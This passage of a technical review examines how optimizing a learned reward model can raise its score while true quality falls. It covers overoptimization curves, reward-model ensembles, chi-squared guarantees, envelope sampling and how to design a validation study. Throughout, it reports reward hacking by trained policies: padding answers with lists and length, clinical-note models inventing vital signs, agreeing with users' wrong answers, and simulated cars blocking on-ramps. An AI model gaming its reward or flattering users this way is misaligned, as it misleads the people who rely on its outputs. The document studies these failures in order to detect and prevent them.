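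$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \operatorname{Cov}(R, \hat R),$$

where both sides refer to the current policy's answers. The true reward rises as long as this covariance is positive and peaks when it reaches zero. A correlation measured before training tells a developer whether the first step will help, but nothing about where the peak is.

### Normal and heavy-tailed errors

Some errors never cause a downturn. Suppose the score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected true reward of an answer with score $u$ is then

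$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \hat R = u] = \mathbb{E}[R] + \big(u - \mathbb{E}[\hat R]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R)}{\operatorname{Var}(R) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

If the true reward and the error both have a standard deviation of 1, half of any gain in score is a gain in true reward. Best-of-1,000 selection raises the score by 4.6 points and the true reward by 2.3. Selecting on the true reward would raise it by 3.2. The ratio of 2.3 to 3.2 is 0.71, which is also the correlation between score and true reward, and the ratio is the same for every n in best-of-n selection. If all errors were like this, a correlation measured once would be enough to predict the result at any optimization strength.

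*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how badly this can go wrong when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper measures drift by the KL divergence, which is also the usual penalty in RLHF. To compute it, take the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, and average over the new policy's answers.

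Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so that an error above 100,000 occurs once in $10^{15}$ answers. A policy that gave such answers once in 10,000 times, and otherwise behaved as before, would raise its average score by at least 10 points at a KL divergence of about 0.002. If the error were instead normal with standard deviation 1, raising its average by 10 points would take a KL divergence of at least 50. A KL penalty would therefore have little effect on the first policy, even though 9,999 of every 10,000 answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for any heavy-tailed score. Training may not find them, since other policies also score highly, but the penalty doesn't rule them out.

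They also looked for heavy tails in practice. The scores that Starling 7B, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. A search for texts with extreme scores also found nothing worth exploiting. A policy that gave the best of these texts as its answer 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of 13. These results suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed too, and they cover only a couple of small models from several years ago.

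Light tails guarantee an improvement only if the error is also independent of the true reward. It isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of quality. Suppose, as Kwa and colleagues do, that the reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly. Ordinary answers, within one standard deviation of the average, get an error with a standard deviation of 2. A very high score is then much more likely to come from an ordinary answer with a lucky error than from an excellent answer. However high the developer sets the bar, the selected answers stay ordinary. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at average quality. It works out at one standard deviation above average, but the conclusion is the same.)

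### The over-optimization curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues wanted to find the point at which further optimization of a language model starts to lower the true reward. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. This gold model labeled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model on each small reward model, by best-of-n selection or by PPO without a penalty for drift from the initial model, and tracked the gold model's score. Most later experiments copied this design.

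Two formulas fitted the results. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was

$$\text{best-of-}n:\; d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad \text{PPO:}\; d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Here $\beta$ measures how strongly the reward model's flaws lower the gold score, not the optimization strength as above. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For PPO, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at 2.7 times that distance.

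For best-of-n, reaching these distances takes many more samples than they suggest, because the KL divergence is only $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If the gold score peaked at n = 100, it would not lose its whole gain until about n = 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula for the gold score after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

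Larger reward models and more training data both improved the gold score. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Penalizing KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

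Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors can't produce a downturn. They attribute most of the downturn to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, but a policy that keeps lengthening its answers eventually makes them worse. Kwa and colleagues similarly conclude that if the errors are light-tailed and the true reward still falls, error and quality must be related, with the most overrated answers also being bad.

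Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would stand up to optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. They found only "some weak evidence" for this, from best-of-1,000 selection. If the guess is right, measuring that loss, which takes little compute, might replace training.

### What later work changed

The same kind of curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy on the human comparisons directly. Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted the policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, about twice as closely as a quadratic in the KL divergence. But their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about as well as the PPO formula, so these data don't favor one over the other.

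True reward doesn't always follow this curve, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of selection among finished answers, in which true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. It can also stay flat. In one case of prompt optimization, a change of wording raised a system's score for explanation quality from 23% to 80% by imitating vocabulary, but the system's precision at finding defects didn't improve. A developer who has seen true reward rise so far therefore can't assume that it will follow the familiar curve from there.

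Retraining the reward model on the current policy's answers should help. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting a PPO run into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wolf and colleagues found that repeated retraining slowed over-optimization, but each round helped less than the one before.

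Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

The $\log M$ part arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers. The analysis assumes that the answers' rewards are independent, so the data carry no information about any other answer, and a policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2M$. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of $2M$ answers is at most $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit by only about 38%. The formula also implies that allowing a KL divergence much beyond $\log M$ gains nothing.

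They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n selection up to n = 8,192. The highest gold score that each reward model reached followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, with an $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99, though plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models. The theory can explain why the gold score levels off but not why it would fall, because it assumes that the reward model is always the best estimate the data allow, in which case harder selection never lowers it. Every answer in the experiment came from an unchanged language model, so the results don't show whether the formula holds when training changes the policy.

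### Reward models that agree until someone optimizes them

All these experiments compare a learned reward model with a gold one. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran the most direct test of whether agreement between *learned* reward models survives optimization. They trained the language model T5 from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, and turned each copy into five reward models, again with different seeds. The resulting 25 reward models for each task and model size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, so a developer could not have used accuracy to choose between them. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

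The reward models' choices differed much more. When two reward models built on different T5 copies each chose the answer they rated highest out of 16, they chose different answers more than half of the time. Each reward model also rated its own choices higher than the other reward models did, and the gap was largest when the other model was built on a different T5 copy. The gap remained in larger models.

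At regular intervals during reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues had pairs of reward models rank the current policy's answers to the same question. The rank correlation between them fell as training went on, especially when the penalty for drift was weak or the reward models came from different copies. So agreement before training did not predict agreement on the answers that training produced. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' guess about equal loss, since the reward models may be equally fragile but fail on different answers.

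When reward models make different errors, one remedy is to optimize the policy on the average of several models. The normal example shows how much this can help. Here, each of five reward models has an error with the same standard deviation as the true reward. The gains below are shares of the gain from selecting on the true reward.

| Errors of the five reward models | Correlation between any two of them | Gain using one | Gain using the average |
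|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.50 | 71% | 91% |
| Half of the error variance shared | 0.75 | 71% | 79% |
| Identical | 1.00 | 71% | 71% |

Each reward model is equally good in all three rows, but the average is worst where the models agree most.

Eisenstein and colleagues found the same pattern. In best-of-n selection of summaries with a single large reward model, the chosen summary beat one from the original policy 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models built on the same T5 copy raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five built on different copies raised it to 90%. In reinforcement learning, policies trained on a single reward model often got worse as measured by a larger reward model, while policies trained on the average of models built on different copies rarely did.

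However, the larger reward model, which was trained on the same human comparisons as the small ones, missed some over-optimization. PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, detected more cases in which further training made the answers worse. Gold-model experiments may also understate over-optimization if the gold model shares errors with the reward models it evaluates.

Averaging reward models didn't prevent five kinds of reward hacking. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but after training on the average, about 50% of the assistant's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because such summaries contain fewer claims that could be false.

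Some developers try to guard against errors by subtracting a penalty where the reward models disagree. This works when only some of the models overrate an answer, but all five overrated lists and long summaries, so there was little disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that disagreement within an ensemble tends to be a good warning of errors near the training data, but the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from that data, which is where reinforcement learning moves the policy.

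### A guarantee close to the starting policy

If the relation between score and true reward weakens with distance, a developer could keep the policy where the relation still holds. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$, measured only over the states and actions of a particular reference policy. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount, so a flaw like Mirage's doesn't disqualify a proxy if the reference policy rarely encounters it.

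Such a proxy comes with a guarantee. Let $\pi_0$ be the reference policy, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\hat R}$ the standard deviations of true reward and score under it. For every policy $\pi$ that does only things $\pi_0$ sometimes does,

$$\frac{G_R(\pi) - G_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{G_{\hat R}(\pi) - G_{\hat R}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\hat R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

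The term $\chi^2$, or chi-squared divergence, is another measure of drift. It is how many times more common the new policy's answers have become, averaged over those answers, minus 1. An answer that has become a thousand times more common counts for about 1,000 here but only 6.9 in the KL divergence.

We can see why the guarantee holds by rescaling the true reward and the score so that both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The score is then $r$ times the true reward plus a remainder with variance $1 - r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average remainder by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so any further gain in score must come from the true reward.

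For best-of-n selection, $\chi^2$ is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$. The next table shows the guaranteed gain for normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.8, alongside the gain if the error is also normal. All gains are in standard deviations.

| n | Gain in score | Guaranteed gain in true reward | Gain if the error is normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.19 | 1.41 |
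| 100 | 2.51 | None | 2.01 |

A correlation of 0.8 guarantees an improvement up to about n = 20, and a correlation of 0.95 extends the guarantee to a little over n = 100. This guarantee is much more useful than EPIC's regret bound, which guaranteed nothing at such correlations in the earlier example with 32 states. But policy gradient training usually goes well beyond this range.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on this result in five settings. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward counted everyone's travel time, and the two correlated under ordinary driving. Without a penalty, the trained cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could flow, and the true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. With a $\chi^2$ penalty on how often the policy visits each situation, the true reward improved to −1,150.

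For a chatbot, training raised the true reward from 16.4 to 16.9 with the $\chi^2$ penalty and to 16.8 with the usual KL penalty, but lowered it to 9.2 with no penalty. Using a penalty made a large difference, but the choice between these two seems to matter little. Both penalties were set to the strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer without access to the true reward couldn't have identified.

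### Checking what the trained policy chose

One engineering study measured agreement before and after optimization. In laser directed energy deposition, a machine builds a metal part by melting on material track by track, and the order of the tracks affects how much the part warps. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Bilevel World-Model Architecture for Scan-Order Optimisation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used 552 simulated track orders to train a fast model to predict the result of a slow physical simulation. On held-out cases, the model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the simulation. They then trained a policy on the model's predictions and ran the full simulation on 32 track orders the policy generated. On these, the rank correlation fell to 0.28.

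With 32 cases, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.28 runs from roughly −0.08 to 0.57, so the true correlation may be close to zero. Part of the drop comes from how Wu and colleagues picked the 32 orders. They chose orders with high predicted scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation even if the fast model's errors stay the same. Cutting the spread of predictions to about a sixth of its original size would by itself lower the correlation from 0.88 to 0.28.

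A narrow range can't explain how poor some of the choices were. The fast model's held-out correlation was highest, at 0.95, for parts with 40 tracks. Yet the best of the eight orders that the policy generated for these parts would have ranked 147th among the 206 orders already simulated. For parts with 16 tracks, where the held-out correlation was 0.79, the best generated order would have ranked second of 78. Either the policy exploited errors in the fast model for the larger parts, or it never learned to find the orders that the fast model scores highly. Either way, the held-out correlation was a poor predictor of how good the policy's orders would be.

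Developers can also do some of their checking before the final training run. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) suppose that an expert can label a small number of answers, which the developer then uses to correct the reward model. If those answers come from the starting policy, the expert will probably never see something that the reward model overrates but the starting policy rarely does. They prove that regret is bounded by the product of the optimization strength, the remaining error on the labeled distribution, and a coverage factor. That factor, like $K$ in EPIC's bound, is large if the optimized policy often gives answers that the labeled distribution rarely contains.

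Envelope sampling is designed to keep the coverage factor small. For each answer, it finds the highest probability that the answer would get from a policy optimized on any reward function within a set distance of the current reward model. The expert then labels answers sampled in proportion to these probabilities. In practice, the developer trains a policy on the uncorrected reward model, samples its answers, and discards many of the most common ones so that rarer ones make up more of the sample.

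The researchers tested this on a language model that writes clinical notes. An AI judge scored the notes for completeness, which rewarded the model for inventing vital signs such as blood pressure. They revised the judge's instructions using only eight labeled notes, with another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, doing the labeling in place of the expert.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
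|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labeling the starting policy's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labeling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the harm, although it barely improved on the untrained model. In a second test, a judge rewarded agreement with users who believed a wrong answer to a trivia question. The language model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time before optimization on this judge and 37.7% after. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the starting policy's answers left the error rate above 33%, while 256 envelope labels reduced it to 2.1%.

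The guarantee assumes that the true reward lies within the set distance of the reward model, which developers usually can't verify. If the reward model has an error that the distance doesn't allow for, the envelope may miss that error too. The method also needs a policy trained on the uncorrected reward model, so it makes that training safer but doesn't replace it.

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 ICML talk, argues that correlation is the wrong way to judge a surrogate metric. It compares optimizing a surrogate to the Watt governor, which adjusts a steam engine's supply of steam to match demand. Both are feedback processes, and optimizing the surrogate stops being useful once improvements in it no longer come with matching improvements in the target.

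This fits the evidence better than a correlation measured once, but it overstates the contrast for training with a penalty for drift. In such training, the covariance over the *current* policy's answers is exactly the rate at which true reward improves as the penalty weakens. In the example with three answers, the correlation had fallen from 0.82 to 0.13 by the time true reward neared its peak. A developer who labeled a fresh sample of answers at that point would have seen little left to gain, even though the score was still rising.

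## What study would justify using a reward distance in place of training?

Labeling a policy's latest answers shows what training has already done, so a developer who wants to skip training needs a forecast. A score can be trusted as a forecast only if someone has computed it for many reward models, trained policies on all of them, and compared the scores with the results. RewardBench 2 did this with PPO for 17 reward models, and Shang and colleagues did it with RLOO for 13, but these are too few to support firm conclusions. The closest template for a larger study is Schultzberg's rule for releasing AI products without a live test. That rule is learned from a team's past interventions, much as a rule for reward models would be learned from past training runs.

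### What will the score decide?

A developer could use a reward distance to rank candidate reward models, discard the worst ones, or certify that one is safe to optimize without checking the result. A distance may be good enough for one of these uses and useless for the others. In PointMaze, EPIC separated the good learned rewards from the bad ones but did not rank the good ones correctly, and under two of the three coverage distributions it would have led a developer to certify the Mirage reward.

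In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) study models that stand in for expensive experiments in chemistry, materials science and machine learning. They prove that the top-scoring candidate is always within a given margin of the best one available if and only if the score never reverses two candidates whose true results differ by more than that margin. High average accuracy doesn't ensure this, because a score can have an $R^2$ arbitrarily close to 1 and still give the worst candidate the highest score.

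Certification needs the most data because it concerns rare failures. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of passing reward models produce a bad policy, a developer needs to test at least 59 passing models and find no failures, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 models, again with no failures. Mistaken rejections do less harm, because discarding a good reward model wastes some work but doesn't put a bad policy into use.

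Before the first training run, the team should write down the decision and the exact score it will use. Skalse and colleagues tested 223 ways of measuring distance, and anyone who can choose from such a list afterwards will probably find one that fits. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under mild assumptions, any measurement that a treatment affects can match the treatment's average effect on the outcome after simple rescaling, so a single match proves little.

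### Which training runs?

The reward models in the study should resemble the ones the developer will later choose between, so they should cover several base models, sources of preference data and training methods. Reward models that share these form a family, and their results are likely to be similar. The study should also vary the starting policy and the optimizer, since RewardBench 2 found opposite correlations for best-of-16 selection and PPO among the same plausible candidates.

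Optimization strength can change which reward model produces the better policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models that are language models and write out their judgments. One comparison is between a model specially trained for judging and an off-the-shelf one, both of which reason before giving a verdict. The policy trained on the specialized model reached a gold rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained on the off-the-shelf model was at 542. The ranking of the two reward models therefore depends on whether a study compares peak ratings or ratings at step 460.

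One run can cover several optimization strengths, because a team can save copies of the policy during training and evaluate each. With 50 reward models, two starting policies, two optimizers and two random seeds, the study takes 400 runs. At the size of the Olmo 3 run, that would take about 45 million GPU-hours, so nearly all of the runs will have to use small models. A sensible plan would include a few large runs to test whether the relation found in small models holds at full size.

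Measuring regret also requires a good policy to compare with. The best policy found in each setting is a safer reference than one trained on the gold reward, because that training can stall. The study should score the finished policies with something other than the gold model used to compute the distances, since mistakes that model shares with some candidates would inflate the correlation.

### How many reward models?

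For a correlation $r$ across $n$ independent reward models, the usual approximate 95% interval is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

With 13 reward models, as in the experiment by Shang and colleagues, a correlation of 0.4 has an interval from −0.19 to 0.78.

The next table gives the number of reward models needed to put the lower limit above a chosen value. The third column assumes that the observed correlation exactly equals the one in the first column. But if the true correlation is 0.8, about half of studies will observe a lower one, so a team that wants an 80% chance of success needs the number in the last column.

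| Correlation | Lower limit must exceed | Reward models, if observed | Reward models, for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 25 | 47 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 27 | 51 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 75 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 (the German cut-off) | 86 | 172 |

Repeating each training run with new seeds gives a more precise average result for each reward model, but it doesn't add independent data points for testing the distance. Suppose a study trains three policies on each of 13 reward models and finds a correlation of 0.4 between the distances and the training results. Treating the 39 policies as independent gives an interval from 0.10 to 0.64, which suggests that the distance works. But the three policies trained on each reward model share one distance, and if that reward model is unusually good or bad for its distance, the results of all three will tend to reflect that. Even if a thousand seeds per reward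 model made the averages almost exact, the interval for a correlation of 0.4 between those averages and the distances would run from −0.19 to 0.78.

Reward models from one family have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the study has 30 reward models in six families of five, and half of the variation in distance and half of the unexplained variation in regret lie between families. By a standard approximation, the 30 models carry about as much information as 15 unrelated ones. A sixth base model therefore adds more information than another five variants of the first.

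Seeds are useful for measuring noise. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the true effects on the evaluation and on users have an $R^2$ of 0.6, but random error in both measurements reduces the observed value to 0.24. He removes this bias by subtracting the known variance of the errors. Two seeds for each of 50 reward models would give 50 estimates of how much training results vary by chance, which is plenty for such a correction.

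### From a correlation to a threshold

Combining different kinds of reward model can create a correlation that is absent within each kind. Schultzberg gives an example with two groups of interventions, where each intervention has two effects. Within each group, the two effects are unrelated and each has variance 1. One group averages −3 on both effects and the other averages +3. In the combined data, each effect has variance 10 and their covariance is 9, so $R^2$ is 0.81. The three reward models with reversed preferences had a similar influence on the correlation in RewardBench 2's PPO results. The analysis should therefore estimate the relation within families as well as across them.

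Some reported correlations lack this check. *R-Align* (2026), a paper on reward models that explain their judgments, reports that ordinary accuracy on one benchmark had a correlation of 0.37 with the performance of the trained policies, while a score that accounts for the soundness of the explanation had a correlation of 0.95. But the comparison includes both baselines and the paper's own reward models, which were designed to give sounder explanations. If the paper's models have higher scores and also produce better policies, the overall correlation could be high even if the score doesn't predict policy performance within either group.

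A harder test is to predict regrets for a family of reward models that the analysis has never seen. The team leaves out every reward model built on one base model, fits the relation to the rest, predicts the missing regrets, and repeats this for each family. Schultzberg suggests regressing the real results on the predicted ones, which should give a line through zero with a slope of 1. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar procedure to test a system that predicts the outcome of an AI agent's attempt at a task while the attempt is still under way. It holds out one of ten language models at a time and sets its criteria in advance. One criterion is whether at least three models have predicted and actual success rates that differ by ten percentage points or more.

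The developer then needs a prediction interval for the next reward model. Let regret be the share of the best available improvement that the policy misses, and suppose the developer can tolerate 0.2. Fifty reward models have distances that average 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The fitted line is regret = 0.8 × distance, and the results scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.05, which makes the correlation 0.85. With 95% confidence, the regret for a new reward model at distance $d$ is below

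$$0.8\,d + 1.68 \times 0.05 \times \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{50} + \frac{(d-0.3)^2}{0.49}}.$$

The line reaches 0.2 at a distance of 0.25, but a reward model at that distance has an even chance of doing worse than the developer can tolerate. The upper limit stays below 0.2 only up to a distance of about 0.14, the counterpart of the surrogate threshold effect. If distances are normally distributed, 6% of candidates qualify. The developer can reject another 29%, those with distances above 0.36, because even their lower limit exceeds 0.2. The remaining 65% still need training.

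So even a very high correlation settles only about a third of the cases. Schultzberg's rule also sends most changes to a live test. With a true $R^2$ of 0.6 and a 10% limit on the risk of a wrong decision, it launches 14% of changes, drops 6%, and tests the other 80%. At an $R^2$ of 0.9, it still tests more than half.

These figures assume that the team knows the relation exactly. Schultzberg also simulated teams that have to estimate it from past interventions, with a 5% limit on the share of launches that don't help users. The rule kept the average share within the limit, but 20% of teams with 100 past interventions exceeded it, as did 13% of those with 200 and 6% of those with 400. The highest share for any team was 17%.

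### Rewards built to defeat the score

An ordinary sample of reward models may contain no Mirage, in which case the study can't show whether the score would detect one. The study should therefore include reward functions designed to fool the score, preferably by someone outside the team who knows the score and the coverage distribution. These could include one that gives high reward in a place the coverage distribution rarely reaches, one that always scores longer answers higher, and one that ranks answers correctly but gives them scores so close together that training barely changes the model.

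Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, did this for a simpler system that learns which of several marketing messages to send. The system trained on a proxy available sooner than the true outcome, which was a purchase or other action weeks later. They simulated customers and gave the proxy its largest upward bias on the message with the worst true outcome. The proxy and the true outcome had a correlation of 0.77 across individual customers but −1 across messages, and a policy that maximized the proxy did 50% worse than choosing messages at random.

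They also built a harmless twin, with the bias in the opposite direction. Its correlation across customers was almost the same, at 0.80, but its correlation across messages was +1, and the policy found the best message. A study of reward distances should include such twins too, because a score that flagged everything would also catch every Mirage. For each trap, the twin could have an error of the same size that makes a bad state look worse instead of better, so that optimization doesn't favor that state.

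The built cases shouldn't enter the main correlation, because their number is arbitrary. Including one Mirage cut the $R^2$ in PointMaze from 0.98 to 0.44 under random coverage, and including two would have cut it further. Reporting these cases as a separate test makes more sense. A score that fails to detect them might still be useful for ranking ordinary candidates, but it shouldn't be used to certify any candidate.

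### Calibrate, then audit

The nearest existing practice is Causal Judge Evaluation, the method that Landesberg and Narayan published in 2025 and revised in 2026. It estimates how good several policies are when accurate labels are expensive and a cheap judge is available:

1. Buy accurate labels for a small share of one policy's answers.
2. Fit a curve that predicts the label from the cheap judge's score, and preferably also from the answer's length, since judges tend to favor long answers.
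3. Let the cheap judge score all the answers of every other policy, convert the scores with the curve, and average them.
4. For each new policy, buy another 50 to 200 labels and test whether the average gap between label and prediction is zero. If it isn't, recalibrate for that policy or refuse to state how good it is.

In a test of the method with 4,961 prompts and five policies, the judge cost about one-sixteenth as much as GPT-5, which provided the accurate labels. With labels on 5% of the answers, roughly 250 in all, the method ordered 99% of policy pairs correctly. It cost about $4 plus the audits, compared with $55 for labeling every answer. The audit flagged the deliberately unhelpful policy for an error of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate of that policy's quality was wrong, but it was still correctly ranked last.

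The 99% is less impressive than the number of prompts suggests, because five policies make only ten pairs, four of which include the unhelpful policy. The figure averages 50 random repetitions with those same ten pairs. Across all sample sizes and label budgets, the average was 94%, compared with 91% for the uncalibrated judge scores. Calibration improved the estimates of quality much more. The 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time with calibration, but never in 50 repetitions without it.

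An audit this small can catch only large errors. If labels scatter around the predictions with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 100 gaps has a standard error of 0.02. An error of 0.31 would be obvious, but one below 0.04 would usually go unnoticed. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) requires a stricter guarantee that makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed and covers several corrections at once. With 16 labels or fewer per audit, its method could not reject anything in any of 2,688 cases. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05, the method needed at least 1,266 labels for each subject area.

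Causal Judge Evaluation audits scores of policies that already exist. This is easier than forecasting what training will produce, because the developer can generate the answers, look at them and pay for more labels if in doubt. In an audit of a reward distance, each "label" is a finished training run. The method could still make a validation study cheaper, because someone has to judge all 400 trained policies. With 100 accurate labels per policy, the study needs 40,000 in total, and a calibrated judge can score the remaining answers.

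Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, consider a bolder substitution, replacing the people in an experiment with language models. When they tested this on the Upworthy headline experiments, the model's raw outputs recovered only 39% of the effect on human readers. A calibration curve learned from human results corrected the shortfall.

The calibration relies on two of the surrogate index's assumptions: Prentice's main criterion, and a relation between surrogate and outcome that stays the same in the new experiment. Persson and colleagues propose a test similar to the audit above, which checks whether the average gap is zero in each arm of a past experiment. Failing the test refutes the first assumption, but passing doesn't prove that it will hold for a new treatment. They conclude that these assumptions are hardest to justify where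 substituting the surrogate for the outcome would help most. The same seems true of reward distances, since developers would benefit most from a forecast for a reward model unlike any they have trained on, and past runs are least informative about such a model.

An audit can miss a harmful violation of a surrogate's assumptions. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) compared seven statistical methods in eleven kinds of simulated experiment, with faults such as direct effects that bypass the surrogate and relations that drift over time. The surrogate index gave the most precise estimates when its assumptions held, but even moderate violations made its intervals unreliable. Some of these violations were too small for a diagnostic test to detect in most datasets. When the sample was raised from 10,000 to 100,000 people, the harmful violations that the test usually missed were smaller,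 but they still occurred.

The same thing happened with real data from an email campaign to 64,000 customers. The surrogate index was off by 25%, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time, but the diagnostic raised a warning in 11% of trials. Chen calls the diagnostic "a warning, not a certificate". He recommends using the surrogate's predictions for everyone and correcting them by the average error in a random sample of true outcomes. This method is robust, but it needs true outcomes in every new experiment. For reward models, that would mean training policies with a random sample of the reward models in each new batch.

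### Doesn't this defeat the purpose?

A reward distance takes seconds to compute, but a study to validate it can take 400 training runs. A developer with only one choice to make should skip the study and train on the candidates. Ma and Zhao prove a version of this. They show that when a model stands in for a more demanding evaluation, certifying that it got one close comparison right takes as many of those evaluations as settling the comparison directly. The study therefore saves training only if the distance is then used for many decisions.

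The distance in the example above settled 35% of cases, which saves seven runs in a round of twenty candidates. If the study's runs are as large as the ones the distance replaces, the study recovers its cost after about 57 rounds. That is too many for most teams, and the optimizer would have changed long before then. If each run in the study costs 1% as much as a full-sized one, the whole study costs as much as four full-sized runs, which is less than the first round of twenty saves. Whether the study saves money therefore depends almost entirely on whether a relation measured in small models holds in large ones.

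Ma and Zhao offer a way to certify the score's choices with fewer training runs. Their audit repeatedly draws a pool of candidates, picks the one with the best score, and trains on only that one. Suppose the developer always chooses from twenty reward models and wants 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the choices are bad. If every choice in the audit turns out well, 59 pools are enough, with one training run each. Testing randomly chosen candidates instead would take on the order of 20/0.05 = 400 runs, because selecting by score favors errors that are rare in a random sample.

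In tests on design problems with known answers, this kind of audit predicted how well a model would select designs much better than $R^2$ did. Screening with audited models cut the number of expensive evaluations by a factor of 25 when the expense of the audit was spread over many uses, and by a factor of 14 in a single campaign of 100 designs.

Reward models fit this scheme imperfectly. Ma and Zhao assume that generating candidates takes no effort, but 59 fresh pools of twenty would require training 1,180 reward models. They also prove that if candidates have nothing in common, a model that takes little compute can't reduce the work of certifying which item on a fixed list is best, because each item needs its own evidence. A developer who wants the best of twenty particular reward models therefore saves no work without assuming that distance relates to regret in the same way for all of them.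 Saving work is easier if the developer only needs a reward model that is good enough.

### When a validation lapses

A validated threshold applies to the conditions that the study sampled. It needs to be checked again for a new optimizer, a new kind of reward model, a different starting policy or stronger optimization than any in the study. A new coverage distribution also requires a new check, because it changes the distances themselves. Ma and Zhao likewise hold that trust in a surrogate model lapses when someone retrains the model or the candidates drift, and they show that the model's own predictions can't restore that trust.

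The check with a new optimizer can be much smaller than the original study. In the example with 50 reward models, results scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 0.05. Training on ten reward models with the new optimizer would estimate the average prediction error to within about 0.03. If that error is close to zero, the team has some reason to keep the old threshold, although ten runs could easily miss a change in the slope. The team could use resilience measures like those used for the surrogate paradox to estimate how large a change would make the threshold unreliable.

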